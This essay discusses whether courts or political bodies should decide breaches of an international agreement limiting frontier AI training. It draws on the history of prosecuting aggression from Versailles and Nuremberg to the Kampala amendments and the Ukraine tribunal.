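# Courts or Political Bodies: Who Should Decide That an International Agreement on Frontier AI Has Been Broken

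## Who decides that a state has broken an AI agreement

Treaties on arms, trade or the environment usually say how to decide whether a party has broken them. Some leave the decision to a court and others to a council of governments, but many assign it to nobody in particular, so each state judges for itself. Since about 2023, researchers and officials have proposed agreements that would limit the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Drafters of these agreements face the same choice, but it is harder because a forbidden training run may be over in weeks and the state hosting it holds most of the evidence.

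Suppose two states, A and B, have signed an agreement on frontier AI. A's intelligence service notices a large new building near a dam in B that draws as much electricity as a fair-sized town. B never declared it as a data centre. A says that B is carrying out a forbidden training run there, and B replies that the machines run weather models. Neither statement is strong evidence by itself, because B would deny the charge even if it were guilty, and A might be mistaken or might only want to see inside B's computing industry.

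A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Its size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For large language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which an agreement forbids or monitors a run. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. Suppose that A and B agreed to forbid runs above that number. With 20,000 chips, each sustaining about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations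 a second, B would pass it in roughly two weeks. Weather simulation also uses FLOP, so the size of the machine is weak evidence that B trained a model over the limit. Weather services now train neural networks too, so B's answer could in principle be true even if the run was over the limit.

### Five steps from suspicion to response

Detection comes first, when somebody notices something odd. A satellite image or a tip from an engineer can be enough. Fact-finding is slower, because it has to establish what goes on inside the building. Inspectors might count the chips, read the operators' logs and estimate how much computation has taken place, with methods that are still immature.

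Determination is the authoritative decision that B has broken the agreement. It differs from fact-finding, although people often confuse the two and in easy cases they nearly coincide. Suppose inspectors report a training run of between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a network that forecasts storms, and both A and B accept the report. Somebody still has to decide whether an estimate that straddles the threshold is good enough evidence of a breach, and whether the agreement covers a model that cannot produce language. More measurement may narrow the first question, but it cannot help with the second, which depends on what the parties agreed.

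The next step is to choose a response, which might be a demand to switch the machines off, a halt to chip sales, sanctions or, at the extreme, force. In the last step, people such as customs officers, bank regulators and soldiers carry out the response. An agreement can work well through the first four steps and fail at the fifth because no government is willing to accept the consequences of acting.

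Different bodies can take different steps. A tribunal is a body of independent judges who hear both sides and apply law to the evidence. A political body is a council or assembly of state representatives who vote on their governments' instructions. A technical secretariat is the permanent expert staff who inspect and report but do not normally decide whether there has been a breach. In the invented case, A's intelligence service could detect the suspected breach and a secretariat could inspect. A tribunal could then rule on whether there was a breach, and a council of member states could choose the sanctions, which the members' customs services would apply. The draft agreements by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, give the ruling to a council instead.

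There are practical reasons to separate inspecting a state from ruling on whether it broke the agreement. A government will admit inspectors more readily if they have no power to condemn it. Ambassadors on the council know which responses their governments will support, but an ally of the accused state will probably vote in its favour whatever the inspectors found. Judges are better protected from political pressure, but they take longer, and the council may ignore their rulings because they can't send troops or withhold export licences.

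At the other extreme, A takes all five steps alone. This is close to the default in international law, which has no general body with compulsory power to rule on breaches. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under those rules, an injured state may respond to a breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending its own obligations towards the offender. Countermeasures may never involve the use of force. If the state is wrong about the breach, its countermeasures are themselves unlawful. For example, A would break the law if it cut off B's chip supply in violation of a trade treaty and B's machines turned out to have been forecasting the weather.

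### Proof and guilt

The decider needs a standard of proof, which sets how sure it must be before finding a breach. In most civil suits, courts in common-law countries ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while in criminal trials they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The choice of standard can decide the dispute. If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that B crossed the threshold, for example, B loses under the civil standard and wins under the criminal one.

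The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has no single standard of proof for all cases. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. It is unsettled whether a forbidden training run would count as such a charge. A political body usually has no stated standard, so each delegate can judge the evidence sufficient or insufficient according to their government's wishes.

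The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The accuser usually carries it, so A would have to prove its case with documents and machines that B controls. The ICJ faced a similar problem in its first contentious case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain had no direct proof of what Albania knew about the mines. Because Albania had exclusive control of its territory, the judges let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, but they kept the burden on Britain and accepted only inferences that left no room for reasonable doubt.

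An AI agreement could go further and reverse the burden of proof for undeclared sites, so that B would have to show that the building complies with the agreement. This would make the procedure much shorter, but it would also give A an easy way to pry into B's commercial and military secrets, since an accusation without evidence might be enough to make B give access to the building.

Higher standards of proof protect the innocent, but they take time to meet. In a July 2026 release, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of experts that advises governments, said that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that by the time it is clear it may be too late to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel was writing about AI policy in general, but its point applies with some force to a two-week training run.

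Whether B is in breach is also a separate question from whether anyone is guilty of a crime. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs and of people it directs or controls. For most obligations, establishing a breach does not require proof that an official intended it. A state in breach must stop the wrongful conduct and repair the damage. If a private company did the training in secret, B is not automatically responsible, but it may be if it promised to take steps to prevent such runs on its territory and did not take them. Criminal guilt applies to an individual, depends on that person's own conduct and state of mind, and can lead to prison. A court might therefore convict the director of a data centre even though B had kept all its promises. B might also be in breach even if no single official knew enough to be guilty. The two questions are linked for the crime of aggression,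 because a court can convict a leader of it only if the state's use of force manifestly violated the UN Charter.

### What the UN's own bodies can decide

Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Security Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It then recommends or decides what to do. It can order sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42, and UN members must carry out its decisions. The Council takes two of the five steps, determining the breach and choosing the response, and leaves states to carry out most of that response.

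The Security Council, however, decides whether peace is under threat, which is a different question from the one between A and B. It can find a threat when nobody has broken a treaty, as it did in 2014 over the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. It could presumably do the same for a training run that its members thought dangerous enough, with or without an AI agreement. It could also find that a plain breach poses no threat. It has no fixed standard of proof for these findings.

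The voting rule is the larger obstacle. A finding under Article 39 needs nine votes in favour from the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends ways to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council votes under Article 39. If B is a permanent member, it can therefore block a finding against itself.

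A state accused of breaking a frontier AI agreement is likely to be a permanent member of the Security Council, able to veto a finding against itself. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned in November 2026 that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The two countries are presumably the United States and China. Unless the permanent members refrained from using the veto, the Council could find violations only by the states that matter least to the agreement.

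No state has a veto at the ICJ, but the court can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. They can consent to a single case, or consent in advance through a treaty clause or a general declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. China has no such declaration in force, and the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s. For the court to hear a dispute between them, the AI agreement itself would probably have to contain their consent. Only states can be parties before the ICJ, so A could not sue the company that ran the machines. A judgment binds the parties. If the loser ignores it, the winner may turn to the Security Council, where the veto applies again.

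### Diplomacy in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no known binding international agreement limits the training of frontier AI. The EU's AI Act is law in the EU, and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Neither forbids a training run because of its size, so A would currently have no agreement to invoke.

The closest thing to a negotiation is between the United States and China. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.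 The American one uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI". The rest is nearly the same. In both, the two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November in the American version and in November in the Chinese.

The talks have produced little so far. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments have only agreed to create the incident channel. A week after Bessent's speech, the public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert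 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). At best, such a channel would help with detection, mainly of incidents that a government chooses to report about itself.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the most substantive promise to come out of the talks, and it does not concern the training of AI. It also appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human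 control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If China accused the United States of letting a machine order a strike, there would be no text to interpret and no inspector to send, so each government would judge its own compliance.

The follow-up exchange was set for 27 November, again under the trade consultations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. As of the late November reports, no outcome of the exchange was public. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على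 تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

The United States acts on its own rules. Global Times reported that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, over the objections of two Chinese ministries. The department did not need anyone to find a breach first. According to VOA, Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An administration with that view seems unlikely to accept an international tribunal with a say over American data centres.

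The accord that Trump and technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September does not fill the gap. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* describes it as a voluntary code of conduct, and The Brussels Times's *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. No other state is a party to it, so foreign governments would have no right to complain of a breach even if it were binding.

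The UN's work is at an earlier stage. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states, was due in Geneva in July 2026, days after the scientific panel released its preliminary report. In November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked states to draw up within the next year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. According to Mediafax, the summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework should help each country develop its own ways to assess and manage risk. Under such a framework, oversight may mean only fact-finding.

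Emmanuel Macron, the French president, went further in a video message to the summit. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles, dpa-AFX reported. Losing market access would be a serious penalty. If it also applied to companies that sign the principles and then ignore them, somebody would have to decide when a company had done so.

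Guterres has also argued for a framework in an open debate of the Security Council, which An ninh Thủ đô covered in *Cần lập rào chắn an toàn cho AI*. Open debates consist of speeches, and the Council makes no finding under Article 39 in them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His successor will be in charge when the second Global Dialogue takes place, which the General Assembly has scheduled for New York in 2027.

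## Prosecuting aggression, from 1919 to the Ukraine tribunal

Since the First World War, governments have argued over whether judges may decide that a state started an unlawful war or only a political body may, and they have tried several ways of sharing that decision between the two. The dispute is a close precedent for the choice facing the drafters of an AI agreement.

Aggression is difficult to prosecute because a court has to find both that a state committed an act of aggression and that the accused had a leading part in it. Everybody accepts that a criminal court decides the second point, but negotiators have fought at almost every conference since 1919 over who should decide the first.

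### The Kaiser's missing trial

In January 1919 the Paris Peace Conference set up a commission to report on who had started the war and what kind of tribunal could try the offenders. Rhea, who worked from the commission's minutes, writes in *The First Attempt to Prosecute the Crime of Aggression* that Britain, France and Italy had agreed a month earlier to demand that the Netherlands hand over Wilhelm II, the former German emperor, as mainly responsible for the war. A sub-commission began collecting official documents on 17 February. By 5 March, sixteen days later, its members had concluded that Germany and its allies had premeditated the war and deliberately violated the neutrality of Belgium and Luxembourg. Their evidence came largely from governments that had just fought Germany.

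The full commission nevertheless advised against putting the start of the war before a tribunal. The *1919 Commission Report on War Responsibility (excerpts)* (1919) gives three reasons. First, the Hague conventions had created ways to settle disputes peacefully, but states were free not to use them, so a war of aggression broke no positive law (no rule that states had enacted). Second, an inquiry into the causes of the war would have to cover many years and many countries, which was a task for "historians and statesmen". Third, during a long inquiry witnesses would disappear, memories would fade and offenders might escape, and the argument over causes might confuse the simpler trials for war crimes.

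The commissioners had no doubt that Germany had broken its treaties on Belgium and Luxembourg, but even for these breaches they saw no basis for a criminal charge. They left the determination to a political body, recommending that the Peace Conference formally condemn the breaches. They added that future law should provide penalties.

The passage about historians and delay came almost word for word from a British memorandum. Rhea takes the memorandum as proof that Britain wanted to try Wilhelm for aggression, but the text he quotes suggests that Britain wanted to charge him over how Germany had fought. The argument from delay is also weaker than it looks, because a formal condemnation needs the same facts as a conviction, and the commissioners thought they had established those facts in sixteen days. A trial would have taken longer mainly because it would have let Germany respond.

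Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, chaired the commission and objected to a trial on another ground. He called the war a "moral crime against mankind" but held that heads of state were immune from prosecution, and he wanted public opinion to judge Wilhelm instead. The peacemakers compromised in Article 227 of the Treaty of Versailles, under which five judges, one from each of the main Allied powers, were to try Wilhelm for an offence against "international morality and the sanctity of treaties". The Dutch government refused to hand him over, so the judges never met.

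### London and Nuremberg

By 1939, 63 states, including Germany, had joined the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which they renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The pact had no penalties and no court. Robert Jackson, the US Supreme Court justice who prepared the American case against the Nazi leaders, nonetheless treated it as the foundation for a crime in *Report to the President by Mr. Justice Jackson* (Jackson, 1945). The report became the official American position. That summer in London, Jackson negotiated the charter of an international tribunal with British, French and Soviet delegates.

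André Gros, for France, did not believe that aggression was already a crime. The minutes of 23 July in *Conference on Military Trials* record his complaint that the delegates, "just four individuals," were declaring acts criminal that nobody had declared criminal before. He preferred to say that people who had planned such acts would face trial as major war criminals, without stating that the acts had already been crimes. Jackson replied that they were indeed codifying the law, at least for this trial. Aron Trainin, a Soviet jurist whose book had treated aggression as a crime, agreed with him on that point. But the Soviet delegation wanted the charter to cover only aggression by the European Axis powers. Jackson thought that this sounded partial and said that a good rule of law "should bind us all."

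The Soviet delegates also said that Allied leaders had already determined at their wartime conferences that the Nazi leaders were criminals, so the judges had only to decide the degree of each man's guilt and his sentence. Clark, in *Nuremberg and the Crime Against Peace*, sees a similar idea in later proposals that a criminal court should take a Security Council finding of aggression as given.

Jackson wanted judges to decide the whole question, but with a tight definition of aggression so that the trial would not become a debate about Germany's grievances. His last draft defined the aggressor as the state that first declared war, invaded or attacked, and said that no political, military or economic consideration could excuse it. The wording came from a 1933 convention that the Soviet Union had signed. The Soviet delegation did not take it up, which surprises Clark, and the final charter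 listed the planning or waging of "a war of aggression" or of a war in violation of treaties, without defining aggression. According to the minutes reprinted in *Defining International Aggression*, Benjamin Ferencz's collection of documents, the British Lord Chancellor took the name of the offence, "crime against peace", from Trainin's book.

The judges at Nuremberg therefore had to work out for themselves what a war of aggression was. They described the seizures of Austria and Czechoslovakia as acts of aggression and the invasion of Poland as an aggressive war. Clark finds no full explanation of the difference and suspects that it depended on whether anyone had fired a shot. The Allies' later law for trials in occupied Germany mentioned invasions as well as wars. That addition brought the annexation of Austria within the crime, and an American court at Nuremberg convicted an official, Wilhelm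 Keppler, for his part in it.

The defence lawyers argued that no one may be punished under a law made after the act. The judges first replied that the ban on retroactive punishment was a principle of justice and did not limit the sovereignty of states. They reasoned that a leader who attacks his neighbours in defiance of treaties must know that he is doing wrong, so letting him go would be more unjust than punishing him. They also held that aggressive war was already a crime by 1939. The states that signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact had renounced war, so war was illegal, and those who planned and waged an illegal war committed a crime. The pact did not mention crimes or courts, but neither did the Hague Convention of 1907 on the conduct of war, and military courts had for years punished soldiers who broke its rules.

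The Hague comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because military courts had punished the mistreatment of prisoners long before 1907, but no court had ever punished a leader for starting a war. Clark calls the step from states' obligations to individuals' guilt a "dramatic leap". The appeal to justice is more persuasive, but it depends on what each defendant knew, and Clark found no passage where the judges settled which defendants had known about the treaties.

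The trial did test the evidence against each defendant. The judges convicted twelve men of waging aggressive war. They acquitted Hjalmar Schacht, who had financed German rearmament, because the prosecutors had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that he knew of the plans for war. A declaration by the Allied leaders would probably not have made an exception for him. The proceedings were also fast, with less than fourteen months between the signing of the charter and the judgment. The Allies had most of the accused in prison and, in Jackson's words, "tons of records" from the German government. The Tokyo tribunal also had its defendants in custody, and the later American courts at Nuremberg had both advantages. A court that tries the leaders of an undefeated state cannot count on having either the defendants or their government's records.

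### Pal and Röling at Tokyo

Eleven judges tried Japan's wartime leaders in Tokyo between 1946 and 1948. The majority followed Nuremberg in treating aggressive war as a crime, but Radhabinod Pal of India would have acquitted every defendant. *The Tokyo Tribunal, Justice Pal and the Revisionist Distortion of History* makes clear that he accepted the tribunal's power to try ordinary war crimes. But he denied that aggressive war was a crime in international law. The Kellogg-Briand Pact did not provide for individual responsibility, and he thought that a state could still judge for itself whether it was fighting in self-defence. He also considered "aggression" too elastic a term to support a conviction. According to Barclay, Pal concluded that the law might turn out to be that "only a lost war is a crime".

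Bert Röling of the Netherlands agreed that aggressive war had not been a crime in the ordinary sense before 1945, but did not think the charge had to fail. He argued that victors had long had the power to lock up people who had started a war because those people were dangerous, as Britain had done with Napoleon. He compared crimes against peace with political offences, where the state acts more because someone is a threat than because they are morally guilty. He therefore concluded that a crime against peace alone could justify imprisonment but not a death sentence.

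The charge of retroactive law lost its force once states defined the crime in advance, which took them until 2010. Pal's other complaint, that the victors were judging the defeated, has lasted longer. The judges at Nuremberg all came from the four victorious powers, and those at Tokyo from countries that had fought Japan or suffered from its conquests. Nobody tried the Soviet Union for its part in dividing Poland or its attack on Finland. Jackson promised that the law would bind everyone in future cases, and later conferences were largely about whether to keep that promise.

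### The Security Council as gatekeeper

While the lawyers prepared for the London talks, delegates in San Francisco were writing the UN Charter. According to the records in *Defining International Aggression*, a Czech delegate warned against giving the Security Council complete discretion over aggression, and Bolivia proposed putting a definition into the text. The great powers resisted, and the Charter does not define aggression. Under Article 39, the Council decides case by case whether aggression has occurred, subject to the veto, which was also an obstacle to the Baruch Plan for nuclear control a year later.

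In 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression to guide the Security Council. The definition lists acts such as invasion, bombardment and the blockade of ports, but the Council may find that a listed act was not aggression, or that an unlisted one was. The Council has seldom used the word "aggression". When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a very clear case, the Council called the invasion a breach of international peace and security rather than an act of aggression.

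In 1994 the International Law Commission drafted a statute for a permanent criminal court. Article 23 barred any complaint of aggression unless the Security Council had first determined that the state concerned had committed the act. The commission reasoned that an individual could be guilty only if a state had committed aggression, and that the UN Charter gave the Council the authority to determine whether one had. The judges would then decide whether the accused had taken part.

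This was the Soviet position of 1945 with a different political body. Under the draft, a permanent member could have vetoed the finding to protect its own leaders or those of its allies. The accused would also have gone to trial after delegates had settled the central element of the crime by a vote, possibly without hearing him.

When states met in Rome in 1998 to turn the draft into a treaty, they could not agree on a definition of aggression or on the Council's role. The permanent members wanted the Council to keep control, while many non-aligned states wanted the treaty to cover aggression without giving the Council a role. On the last day, they agreed to postpone the decision. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) listed aggression among the court's four crimes, but Article 5 barred the court from acting on it until the members had adopted a definition and set the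 conditions for its jurisdiction. Article 5 also required the new provision to be consistent with the UN Charter.

Both sides could accept the reference to the Charter because they read it differently. Clark, who represented Samoa in the later talks, lists the questions it left open. One was whether aggression existed in law only once a UN body had said so. Another was whether only the Security Council could say so, or whether the General Assembly and the International Court of Justice could as well. A third was whether the accused could contest such a finding at trial. The members spent another twelve years on these questions.

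### What states agreed at Kampala

The ICC's members adopted a definition of aggression by consensus in Kampala, Uganda, in June 2010, as a new Article 8 bis. An act of aggression is a state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another state, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. The article repeats the General Assembly's 1974 list of acts that qualify. The crime consists of planning, preparing, initiating or carrying out such an act. Only a person able to control or direct the state's political or military action can commit it, so ordinary soldiers cannot be prosecuted for it.

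The act must also be a "manifest" violation of the Charter by its character, gravity and scale. In an understanding adopted with the amendments, the members added that none of the three is enough by itself. A border skirmish may be plainly illegal but too small. A large operation to stop a massacre might fail the test because lawyers seriously disagree about its legality. The prosecutor must prove that the accused knew the facts that made the violation manifest, but not that he drew the right legal conclusion from them.

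The procedure is in two further articles. If the Security Council itself refers a situation to the court, the prosecutor can go ahead against the leaders of any state. If a member state refers it, or the prosecutor acts on her or his own initiative, Article 15 bis sets out a longer route:

1. The prosecutor examines the available information and concludes that there is a reasonable basis for an investigation.
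2. The prosecutor checks whether the Council has determined that the state committed an act of aggression, and notifies the UN Secretary-General.
3. If the Council has made such a determination, the investigation can begin.
4. If six months pass without one, the prosecutor may ask the court's Pre-Trial Division, which has at least six judges, to authorise the investigation. For other crimes a chamber of three is enough.
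5. The Council can still stop the case for twelve months at a time under Article 16 of the Statute, but only by adopting a resolution.

The compromise lies in the last step. The 1994 draft required the Council to act before a case could start, whereas under the Kampala rules a case can proceed unless the Council acts to stop it. A permanent member therefore cannot protect an accused leader with its veto. It needs eight other members to vote with it to stop the case, and any other permanent member can keep the case going by vetoing the decision.

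Under Article 15 bis, a finding of aggression by any body outside the court does not bind the judges. If the Council found that a state had committed aggression, the prosecutor could begin investigating at once, but the trial judges could still acquit the defendant if they were not convinced beyond reasonable doubt that the act was aggression.

The permanent members got their protection instead from the rules on whose leaders the court can try. Unless the Council refers the case, the court may not try an act of aggression committed by nationals of a state outside the ICC or on such a state's territory. That exempts China, Russia and the United States. A member state can also opt out by lodging a declaration before it acts. For war crimes, the court can also try a foreigner for what he did on the territory of a member or of a state that has accepted its jurisdiction. Its judges could therefore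 issue a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, but could not have issued one for the invasion itself.

### Activation in 2018 and the review of 2025

The amendments needed thirty ratifications and a further decision by the members, who activated the court's jurisdiction over aggression from 17 July 2018. During the talks, France and Britain, both ICC members, successfully argued that a member that never ratified the amendments should not have to opt out of them. Under the activation resolution, the court may not act if either the attacking or the attacked state is a member that has not ratified, unless the Council refers the case. The resolution also reaffirms the judges' independence, which leaves them a little room to read the treaty differently.

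As of 2025, fewer than half of the court's members had ratified the amendments on aggression. Neither France nor Britain had done so, and the court could not try the leaders of any permanent member of the Security Council for aggression unless the Council referred the case. The six-month wait and the special panel of judges are therefore safeguards for cases that can hardly involve a great power.

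The court's members met in New York in July 2025 to review the amendments. Germany, Vanuatu and several other states proposed treating aggression like the court's other crimes, so that the court could prosecute it even if only the attacked state had accepted its jurisdiction. France and Britain were among those opposed. The members did not adopt the amendment and agreed to return to the subject in 2029.

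### A tribunal for one war

The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, eleven members of the Security Council voted for a resolution deploring the aggression, and Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly passed a similar resolution on 2 March by 141 votes to 5, but the Assembly cannot order anyone to stand trial. The ICC had no jurisdiction over the crime of aggression in this case because Russia is not a member.

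Ukraine and its allies decided to create a separate court. They first wanted to set it up through the UN but eventually did so through the Council of Europe, according to Radio Svoboda's *"Это соглашение – не мечта"* (2026). Ukraine and the Council of Europe signed the founding agreement on 25 June 2025. Iryna Mudra, a deputy head of the Ukrainian president's office, said in LB.ua's *Статут Спеціального трибуналу щодо агресії проти України готовий* (2025) that the court's Statute builds on the Kampala definition and the General Assembly's 1974 list. The Statute also allows trials in the accused's absence. The prosecutor can proceed without a Security Council determination, and the judges will decide for themselves whether Russia committed aggression.

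States also keep influence through a management committee of participating governments, which will approve the budget and elect the prosecutor and the fifteen judges, whom an independent panel proposes. The participants have promised to respect the independence of the proceedings, according to Investor.bg's *36 държави се присъединиха към Специалния трибунал за престъплението агресия срещу Украйна*. But almost all of them have condemned the invasion, and Russia has rejected the tribunal as illegitimate. Pal's complaint about victors' justice applies here in an unusual form, because the states setting up the court are not yet victors.

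The prosecutor can indict Putin while he is president, but the Statute requires the judge to suspend the case until he leaves office or Russia waives his immunity. The same rule covers a serving prime minister or foreign minister, while other commanders and officials can face trial without that wait. Two official statements are each partly right but leave Putin's position unclear. Mudra said that even serving leaders would have no immunity. Interfax-Ukraine's *Special Tribunal's investigations to begin in 2026* (2025) reported that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, had been more careful a month earlier and spoke of "certain restrictions" while people hold office.

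At a meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026, 34 members of the Council of Europe, along with Australia, Costa Rica and the EU, declared that they intended to join the tribunal's management committee, according to the Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for Ukraine*. The committee can start work once sixteen participants have completed their domestic procedures. Ukraine became the tenth when its parliament voted to join on 25 November, as Kyiv Independent's *Parliament backs Ukraine's joining management committee of special tribunal on Russian aggression* reported, and officials expect the tribunal to open in 2027. Three days after the vote, UNN's *Zelenskyy signed the law on Ukraine's participation* reported that six more ratifications were still needed.

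Kallas had hoped for proceedings in 2026. If the new date holds, the tribunal will open about five years after the full-scale invasion. Most of that time was spent finding a legal basis that Russia could not veto and governments willing to pay, and the rules of evidence added little to the delay. Prosecutors began assembling the file at a centre in The Hague in 2023, as Ukraine's prosecutor general recalled in Interfax-Ukraine's *Special Tribunal moves toward real launch*. An existing court with jurisdiction over both Russia and Ukraine would have saved most of that time.

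### The argument for the Security Council

The legal argument for letting the Security Council decide first rests on the UN Charter. In Article 24, UN members gave the Council primary responsibility for peace, and under Article 39 it "shall determine" whether an act of aggression has taken place. Under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any other treaty, so states cannot give the Council's powers to a court by signing a new treaty. A court cannot convict a leader of aggression without deciding whether the state committed it, so if this argument is right, the court has to wait for the Council.

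The Charter argument shows that the Security Council may determine aggression. Its weak premise is that no other body, including a court, may do so. The Charter calls the Council's responsibility for peace and security "primary", which implies that others may have a secondary role, and they have used it. The General Assembly found in 1951 that China had engaged in aggression in Korea, and the International Court of Justice has ruled on unlawful uses of force without waiting for the Council. The purpose of an Article 39 finding is to open the way to sanctions or force, so the Council's choice of words over Kuwait did not mean that Iraq was innocent of aggression.

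A stronger argument for the Council is practical. Wars often end through a deal with the people who started them. A leader who expects prison after the war has less reason to stop fighting, and a prosecutor cannot withdraw charges because a ceasefire has become possible. A political body can weigh the chance of peace against the value of a trial, and it answers to governments that will have to live with the result. The talks over Ukraine show that the concern is real. According to Investor.bg, a 28-point peace plan in 2025 included the idea of a general amnesty for war crimes.

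The Kosovo war provides some evidence against the worry that a trial may wreck a peace deal. Prosecutors at the UN's tribunal for Yugoslavia announced an indictment of Slobodan Milošević in May 1999, during the war, and he accepted terms for ending it about a week later. This is only one case, and the charges did not include aggression. The main reply is that the Council can already suspend a trial under Article 16, so it does not need the power to prevent the court from ever looking at the facts. The permanent members would answer, fairly, that a suspension requires their agreement, which may be hardest to reach in the wars where it matters most.

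### The argument for judges

Supporters of judicial independence argue that a criminal rule must apply equally to everyone in the same position. Five states can block any Security Council finding against themselves or their friends, so if aggression were a crime only when the Council found that it had occurred, it would be a crime for the leaders of some states and not for others. They also argue that a defendant has the right to contest every element of the charge before the people who will convict or acquit him. If the judges must accept the Council's finding, he loses that right on the most important element.

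The fairness argument seems to me decisive against letting the Council's finding bind the judges, and the drafters at Kampala evidently agreed, since they left the judges free to disagree with the Council. The equality argument has had less success. After Kampala, the rules on membership still kept the same great powers out of the judges' reach. The new tribunal for Ukraine covers only one war. No comparable court examined the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whose legality many governments disputed, and the United States and Britain would presumably not have agreed to one.

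Defenders of the courts can reply that selective justice is still worth having, and that a state outside a treaty is in a different position from one with a veto. A state outside the treaty cannot stop the court from trying others, but a veto holder can shield even an ally that accepted the rules. Critics of the courts can say that judges are political too, because governments elect and pay them. Schacht's acquittal is some sign that judges from hostile states can still decide a case on the evidence, although the four powers that appointed them had already won the war and had little to lose from an acquittal.

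### What an AI agreement could borrow

The Charter argument for the Security Council would mostly not apply to an AI treaty. Article 39 mentions aggression by name, but nothing in the Charter gives the Council the task of deciding whether a state has broken such a treaty. The parties could assign that decision to judges, to a council of their own or to both.

If the parties wanted both a court and a political body to have a role, the voting rule from Kampala would be worth copying. If state A accused state B of training a model above the limit, a tribunal could hear the case unless a council of member states voted to suspend it, perhaps because A and B were close to a settlement. B could not block the case alone. The parties could also copy the rule that a political body's finding does not bind the judges.

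An AI agreement would have to drop the six-month wait. B's run in the invented case takes about two weeks, so B could finish thirteen such runs, one after another, in the time the ICC's prosecutor must give the Council. That delay is tolerable for aggression because a trial punishes leaders for a war that has already begun, but an AI agreement is supposed to stop the conduct while it is still going on.

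A "manifest" test would help with borderline measurements. The inspectors' estimate in the invented case straddled the limit, so it would not show a manifest breach, but an estimate several times above the limit probably would. However, a careful violator could stay just below whatever margin the judges accepted. The quarrel at Nuremberg over wars and invasions also suggests that drafters should decide in advance whether their limit covers, for example, a weather model or a series of smaller runs whose results an operator combines.

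Copying the ICC's exclusions for the crime of aggression would be a mistake. If the AI agreement exempted training runs on the territory of non-parties, a company could move its chips to a non-party state. Letting parties opt out would be worse, because the states with the largest data centres have the strongest reason to do so. But those states may refuse to sign without such exemptions, as the conduct of the Security Council's permanent members towards the court since 1998 suggests.

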